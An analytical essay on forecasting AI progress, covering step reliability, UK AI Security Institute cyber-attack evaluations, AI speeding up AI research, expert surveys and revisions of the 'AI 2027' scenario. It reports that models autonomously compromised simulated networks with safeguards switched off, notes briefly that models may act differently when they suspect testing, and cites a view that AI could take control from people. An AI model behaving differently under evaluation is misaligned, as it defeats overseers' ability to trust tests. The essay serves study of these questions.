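Because errors accumulate over a long task, gradual improvement can look like a jump. If a task has *n* steps and one mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* has a *p*ⁿ chance of success. The following figures are for a task with 20 steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
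| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task has 20 steps and every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 80% adds about one percentage point to the final score. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds 46 points, though the increase per step is less than half as large.

Someone who measures the reliability of individual steps can see this coming. If it has risen from 80% to 90% to 95% in successive models, the formula shows that success on the whole task will soon be common. Counting only completed tasks gives much less warning. In ten attempts, an agent with 80% reliability per step has an 89% chance of failing every time, and an agent with 90% reliability still has a 27% chance. An observer could therefore see two models score zero out of ten, conclude that there had been no progress, and be surprised by the next model.

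Even with step-by-step data, small errors in estimated reliability can change the forecast a lot. If an agent's true reliability is between 93% and 97% per step, its chance of completing 20 steps is between 23% and 54%. Real steps also differ in difficulty. If 19 steps are easy and one requires an idea that no current model can produce, average reliability is a poor guide, because no model can complete the task until it can produce that idea.

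Published results from the UK AI Security Institute allow a rough check of this arithmetic. The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 never finished it.

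If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 95% and 98% per step, and the two models would have finished about 22% and 46% of their runs. Both finished fewer, as one would expect if later steps are harder, though ten runs each are too few to be sure. Mythos Preview substantially improved on the previous model's average number of steps, but completing the whole attack was an ability that no earlier model had shown.

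### The Zero Energy result

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

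The tests did not reproduce a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions made the network easier to break into, but they don't explain why one model failed every time and the next succeeded every time.

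We cannot tell from the counts of completed runs whether this was steady progress or a real jump. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 76%. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. For an imaginary task with 20 equal steps, those rates correspond to 98.6% and 93% reliability per step. The whole change could therefore be explained by an improvement of less than six percentage points per step, or by a jump from having no chance of success.

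Graded tests of the same two models make the leap look less likely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that success rates rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest tier. These are large gains between consecutive models, but Sol could already solve some of the easy, medium and hard challenges.

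There is also some evidence of a change in kind. The institute found that both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses, which it had not seen on its earlier networks. If Zero Energy could only be solved that way, Sol may have lacked an essential ability, and better reliability on familiar steps would not have helped. A record of how far Sol got in each failed run would help settle the question.

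A pass rate can exaggerate progress, but it can also hide progress once a model succeeds every time. Both Astra models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The AI Security Institute had already had trouble estimating the trend before Zero Energy. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models did considerably better than either trend predicted. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said it was unclear whether those models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved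 all six on every attempt, so the tests could not establish the limit of its ability.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI might develop beyond human level, finds that scaling laws have been highly predictive over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down. A forecaster can be reasonably confident about the next point on a well-measured curve and still know little about an ability that nobody has measured step by step.

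### Ability that a first test misses

A failed test shows only that a model did not succeed with the prompt, tools and running time that the testers gave it, and another tester might get a better result. The institute acknowledged that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. It also described the Astra results as a floor on what those models could do.

Running time can greatly affect how well a model performs. The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its trend comparable over the years, although it allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Recent models gain more than older ones from a larger allowance, so a fixed limit understates both ability and progress.

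A model can also improve without changing its name. After the institute published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a later version from the same training effort. This version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before.

Some methods for drawing out a model's abilities do not work on small models, so a developer who tries them first on a small model, which is cheaper, might reasonably abandon them. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write intermediate steps helped with mathematical problems only once models had around 100 billion weights. Training models to follow written instructions made those with eight billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks but helped much larger ones. Other researchers soon obtained the benefit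 from instruction training in smaller models of a different design.

A model can have an ability before anybody finds out how to use it. The delay may be short, as with the two settings that tripled Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, or it may last for years. A chart of public scores shows when somebody found out how to use the ability, so a government that waits for a public demonstration may be responding to an ability that has existed for some time. Models may also act differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in use harder to predict.

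### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters would face these difficulties even if people did all the research. As AI takes over more of that work, the rate of progress may change, and past trends contain little information about how much.

In 2025, Davidson and Eth examined whether AI that improves its own software could make progress accelerate without more chips. Their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. But later improvements are harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1, because research capacity then grows faster than the difficulty, and slows if *r* is less than 1.

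In this simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take the following times.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

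The first doubling is the same in every row, so a forecaster who had seen only that doubling could not tell which row growth would follow. With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. Since that is impossible, the formula must stop applying at some point. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems, such growth usually meets obstacles and slows, forming an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research, which has only just begun.

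The main argument against runaway progress is that research has bottlenecks. Suppose a ten-week project consists of four weeks of programming and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, which is less than 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would only reduce the project to six weeks. Extra AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

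A researcher who chooses better experiments can loosen this bottleneck by running fewer of them. If AI also halved the number of experiments, the ten-week project would take 3.4 weeks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability, which it calls experimental research taste, by giving 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on one specialised chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

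The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Roughly speaking, it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

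However, the models' final scores did not accelerate. They doubled relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both results can be true because progress usually slows during a run. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours gaining the final few points, a model that is only slightly better may reach the expert's score in half the time. As with emergent abilities, whether there was a sudden change depends on what one measures, though both measures here are continuous.

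Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model. The probability that better research taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, and there are good reasons for caution. The test problems had clear scores and fitted on one chip, while leading companies run far larger experiments in parallel. The test also supplied the problems, so it could not measure how well a model chooses what to work on. When they withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

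None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the result may not reflect a limit specific to AI. Genewein and colleagues observe that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes. AI could therefore speed up research for some time without a major invention, although the small changes might eventually run out.

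Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an unusually good result for one Gemini model to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International covered the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

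These statements conflict less than they seem to. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall rate of progress stays steady, because the rate would have fallen without AI. The company may also have changed its assessment as newer models came into use. But the October report is the stronger evidence about the period it covers, because it gave measurements while the interview gave an opinion. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably because of AI, which suggests that one company's experience may not apply to another.

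Sarma and colleagues consider automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability. They suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, forecasters who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions. Google DeepMind's 88% figure doesn't show how close the company is to that point, because it counts a code change needing one human comment the same as one mostly written by a person. AI companies are best placed to collect better figures, but each has reason to keep them from competitors and regulators.

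## Expert judgement and how past forecasts turned out

No measured trend gives a date for advanced AI by itself. Someone must judge which trend to trust, how long it will last and what level of ability would count as advanced. Forecasters collect such judgements in several ways, and enough of their predictions have now reached their target dates to compare them with what happened.

### How a judgement becomes a forecast

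The cheapest method is to survey many experts once and combine their answers. A survey shows what a profession believes, but respondents lose nothing by being wrong. In an expert panel, researchers question the same people every few months, so a change in the average answer comes from members changing their minds rather than from different people replying.

Forecasting tournaments score people's forecasts once the outcomes are known. A common rule is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25. People with the best results are known as superforecasters. *The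 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their advantage in geopolitical forecasting lasts for several years. Tournaments can therefore identify good forecasters, but only on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents means that traders think the chance is roughly 30%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it, which attracts well-informed people. Markets work less well for distant dates, because buying a contract ties up money until then. If savings earn 4% a year elsewhere, someone who thinks an event ten years away has a 50% chance should pay only about 34 cents for the contract.

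A scenario is a detailed, dated story of how events might unfold. It is almost certain not to come true in full. If it contains ten independent developments, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. But a scenario gives events an order and dates, so readers can check whether they are happening in that order and how fast.

### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 researchers. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. That is higher than the 4% of another large survey, but most of the people contacted did not answer.

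In a survey by Grace and colleagues, one group of 1,714 respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

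| Question | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have predicted when AI would be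 adopted, despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, which its wording rules out.

The wording of the task question itself also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years away. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

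Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from cues in the question. The date of 2047 is therefore weak evidence of when such machines will arrive. Changes between surveys that use the same wording should be more informative, but they can also be hard to interpret. The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the twelve months that included the launch of ChatGPT. In those twelve months, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, though 11 of them moved later. Researchers had become much more optimistic about when machines could do every task without expecting them to do most of the specific tasks much sooner.

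The headline dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. If half the respondents give a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half give 10%, the average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's median date even though nobody gave a 50% chance.

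Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported similar results from an older poll. The median estimate gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Nobody can check these long-range dates yet, but some narrower predictions have already failed.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. These problems make good forecasting questions because each is precisely stated and had gone unsolved for decades.

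In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, which implies about 2050. AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2024 with 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the new median as about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 survey implied.

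The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Its members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Despite this effort, they disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% or more that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

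In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. The forecast event came less than two years after the second survey and more than 25 years before the researchers' median date.

How the panel's forecasts compare with the outcome depends on the terms of the question. If AI had to solve a problem alone, judges would have to decide how much human help to allow. If substantial assistance from AI was enough, a proof produced with AI qualifies. If the question required the prize itself, it would stay open for longer, because the institute's rules require the solution to be published and then accepted by mathematicians over at least two years. On either of the broader readings, the experts at 81% did better than those at 30%, with Brier scores of 0.04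 and 0.49. But we can't tell from either number whether they thought it might happen in 2026, because a forecast for 2040 covers 15 years.

One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the answers might not be probabilities. Someone sure that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even if they thought it almost impossible for "rapid" to be the most popular choice.

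### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and had published his own forecasts, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. A forecaster who expected whatever those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

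| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
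| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were too low, and most people's were even lower. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

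Todd traces the early errors to two causes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, a model's odds of success tend to grow by a constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to almost 20%, not to 12%.

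This scorecard may not generalize, partly because Todd wrote in October about questions that mostly close at the end of December. By then a forecast could already have proved too low, but hardly any could have proved too high. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may yet prove too high.

The questions also overlap. Better models raise scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen time horizons and bring in revenue, so five misses in the same direction may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. Progress was also unusually fast in these 18 months, so a forecaster who gave equal weight to the slow and fast trends would have looked too cautious. The same forecaster might have looked too bold if the slower trend had returned.

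The forecasters' stated uncertainty also matters. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range. If those were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall direction, and on at least one measure superforecasters were no more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year, while experts expected 3.4 hours and the public expected 3. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, experts by 2030, and the public by 2037.

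None of these objections can explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath. The score passed Todd's 2026 forecast in 2025, and by September 2026 it had almost reached his 2030 forecast of 97%. Forecasters in the long-range surveys made the same mistake about mathematics, on questions that Todd did not choose. They did underestimate how quickly AI would improve at problems with definite answers.

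### Predictions that came too early

Earlier forecasters often made the opposite mistake. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Sixty years later, nobody has shown that they can.

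More recent predictions have failed too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four it counted as wrong were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

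A success rate of one in five seems hard to reconcile with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Part of the difference is that the website counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true a year late, while Todd allows for delay. Amodei's prediction looks more like a delay, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but radiologists still have jobs, contrary to the prediction about them. The website also selects the most prominent claims, which tend to be bold, and five settled cases are too few for the rate to mean much.

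How forecasts go wrong also seems to depend on their subject. People underestimated scores on tests, where a model only has to give the right answer. The failed promises were mostly about jobs, where employers, customers and regulators also have to change what they do. Company leaders also have a reason to be optimistic, because confident forecasts help them raise money and recruit staff.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

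*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario. It follows a fictional American company whose AI takes over more and more of the work of building better AI, until superhuman systems arrive in 2027. Its five authors wrote one period at a time until they reached the end, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The published version has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one in which they slow down.

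Many readers took the title as a prediction. The authors later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest spread over later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls in 2029.

The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times. The forecasts cover different milestones that are easy to confuse. An "automated coder" exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter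 standard than most definitions of advanced AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029; Lifland's: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028; Lifland's: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely during 2027 |
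| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's new measurements of time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. The required horizon is a guess, so this single judgement changed the forecast without any change in the trend.

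By August they had two more ways to estimate the date, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also compared events with the original scenario and estimated that progress was 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

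The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute it chiefly to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold acceleration, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

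Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new evidence. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Because the model had assigned such a low probability to the present, it may be flawed, and filtering its results would not correct the flaw. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate was also uncertain, and several of the simpler methods relied on reports from Anthropic's own staff.

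In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's finding but disagrees about what follows from it. He argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research supports an early date for a superhuman AI researcher, but does not show how quickly such a researcher could produce a system that surpasses experts in every field. That second step may require data from outside AI research, which developers can only collect slowly. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually disagree about this step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's progress owed a good deal to having more chips for experiments.

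The project's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from the political one, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If governments slow AI down and the milestones are not reached on time, nobody will know whether the original dates were right.

### Arrival dates in late 2026

METR's report also led other people to revise their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions. The most alarming is from Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until they have much better safeguards.

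The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his timeline considerably. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

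Others have stayed closer to their earlier views. Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
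| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus users, April 2026 | First "general AI system" | Median of 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Researchers in the 2023 survey of Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median of 2047 |

The table makes the disagreement look simpler than it is, because each row has a different event.

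Erdil disagrees strongly with Lifland and colleagues about what is most likely, but their probabilities for the next few years are closer. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a similar event a 35–65% chance before 2028. A government that took Erdil's 20% seriously would have reason to make many of the same preparations as one that accepted the higher estimate. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts this way, to choose which futures to prepare for, rather than building a plan around one date.

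### Technical and political forecasts

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them mainly by predicting technical progress. The main example is "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. Its estimate for the largest training run of 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, was close.

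The social predictions fared worse. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological networks, and AI that changed people's political opinions. Propaganda grew less than he had feared, the internet did not split, and he now thinks he was probably wrong about persuasion. The later scenario follows a similar pattern. In it, China brings its AI companies and chips under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. In August its authors said their forecast of public attention to AI was their biggest numerical error, although they attributed part of the error to their choice of survey question.

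Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters can extend a steady trend, but no chart shows how voters will respond to lost jobs or whether the United States and China will negotiate. This seems mostly right, but there are exceptions. The 2021 scenario correctly predicted a political event, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. And the worst misses of 2026 were technical, about mathematics. Technical forecasters have been good at predicting the direction and order of developments, but much less reliable about their speed.

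Near misses also complicate political forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that by 2028 a government would restrict the release of an AI system because of its dangers, and a 75% chance that one would by 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting a release because the company had already released the models, so the forecast event is still recorded as not having occurred.

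### AI systems as forecasters

AI may be able to make some of these judgements itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, such as who will win an election. They have done so on ForecastBench, a continuing test, and in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament. The leaders are specialised systems from small companies, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. (Alexander is also one of the authors of "AI 2027".)

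An AI can answer hundreds of narrow forecasting questions in an afternoon, including ones that matter to a single city or company. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and prediction markets cover only questions that interest enough traders.

Conditional questions are sometimes more useful than standard ones. For example, a government considering a limit on the size of training runs wants to know what would happen with and without it. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts would influence more decisions if they addressed such questions. AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The experts Alexander interviewed expect AI to improve gradually but think it is still behind the best human forecasters.

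Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. Suppose countries tend to restrict AI after a serious accident. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in countries with restrictions, even though the restrictions prevent some. To isolate the effect of restrictions, researchers would have to compare countries with the same history. They can't replay real history, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

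AI progress is even harder to forecast. In summer 2026, the leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one within months. One surprise proves little, but Alexander reports that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts deny that AI is especially hard to forecast.

The usual forecasting techniques start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust for the details. That works for elections, which are frequent. No system has ever matched skilled people across most cognitive work, so a forecaster has to choose which past events resemble the arrival of one, and different choices lead to very different probabilities. An AI that has learned from thousands of forecasting questions with known outcomes has to make the same choice, and its record on elections is not evidence that it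 would choose well.

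## From capability to impact

Most AI forecasts give a date by which some system will be able to do something. A government cannot tell from that date when jobs might disappear, nor can a company tell when its competitors will work differently. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three events that forecasts often merge. A capability first exists when one system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built it into widely used products or ways of working. Societal change begins when AI measurably affects the economy, security or relations between countries.

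### AGI in 2030, no effect on jobs until 2045

An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different events. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2030 and spends a year testing it. Insurers and law firms start using it for a few tasks in 2032, but most need until the late 2030s to connect it to their records, settle who is liable for its mistakes and retrain their staff. They then cut jobs slowly, by not replacing people who leave, and the change in total employment becomes clear only around 2045.

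The gaps between the events vary widely. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the manufacturing sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

The date of the third event also depends on what statistics can detect. If 30% of workers use AI and each saves 5% of their time, together they save 1.5% of all working time. If they turn half of that into extra output, the economy produces about 0.75% more. That is a lot of money, but it would be hard to distinguish from the extra growth in an ordinary good year.

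### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for about five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

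The developers defined each task before the toss, so the researchers could compare how long similar work took with and without AI. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, but those counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for instance if AI writes longer code that does the same thing.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts 38%.

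Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the AI's low reliability and the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, which left AI less to add.

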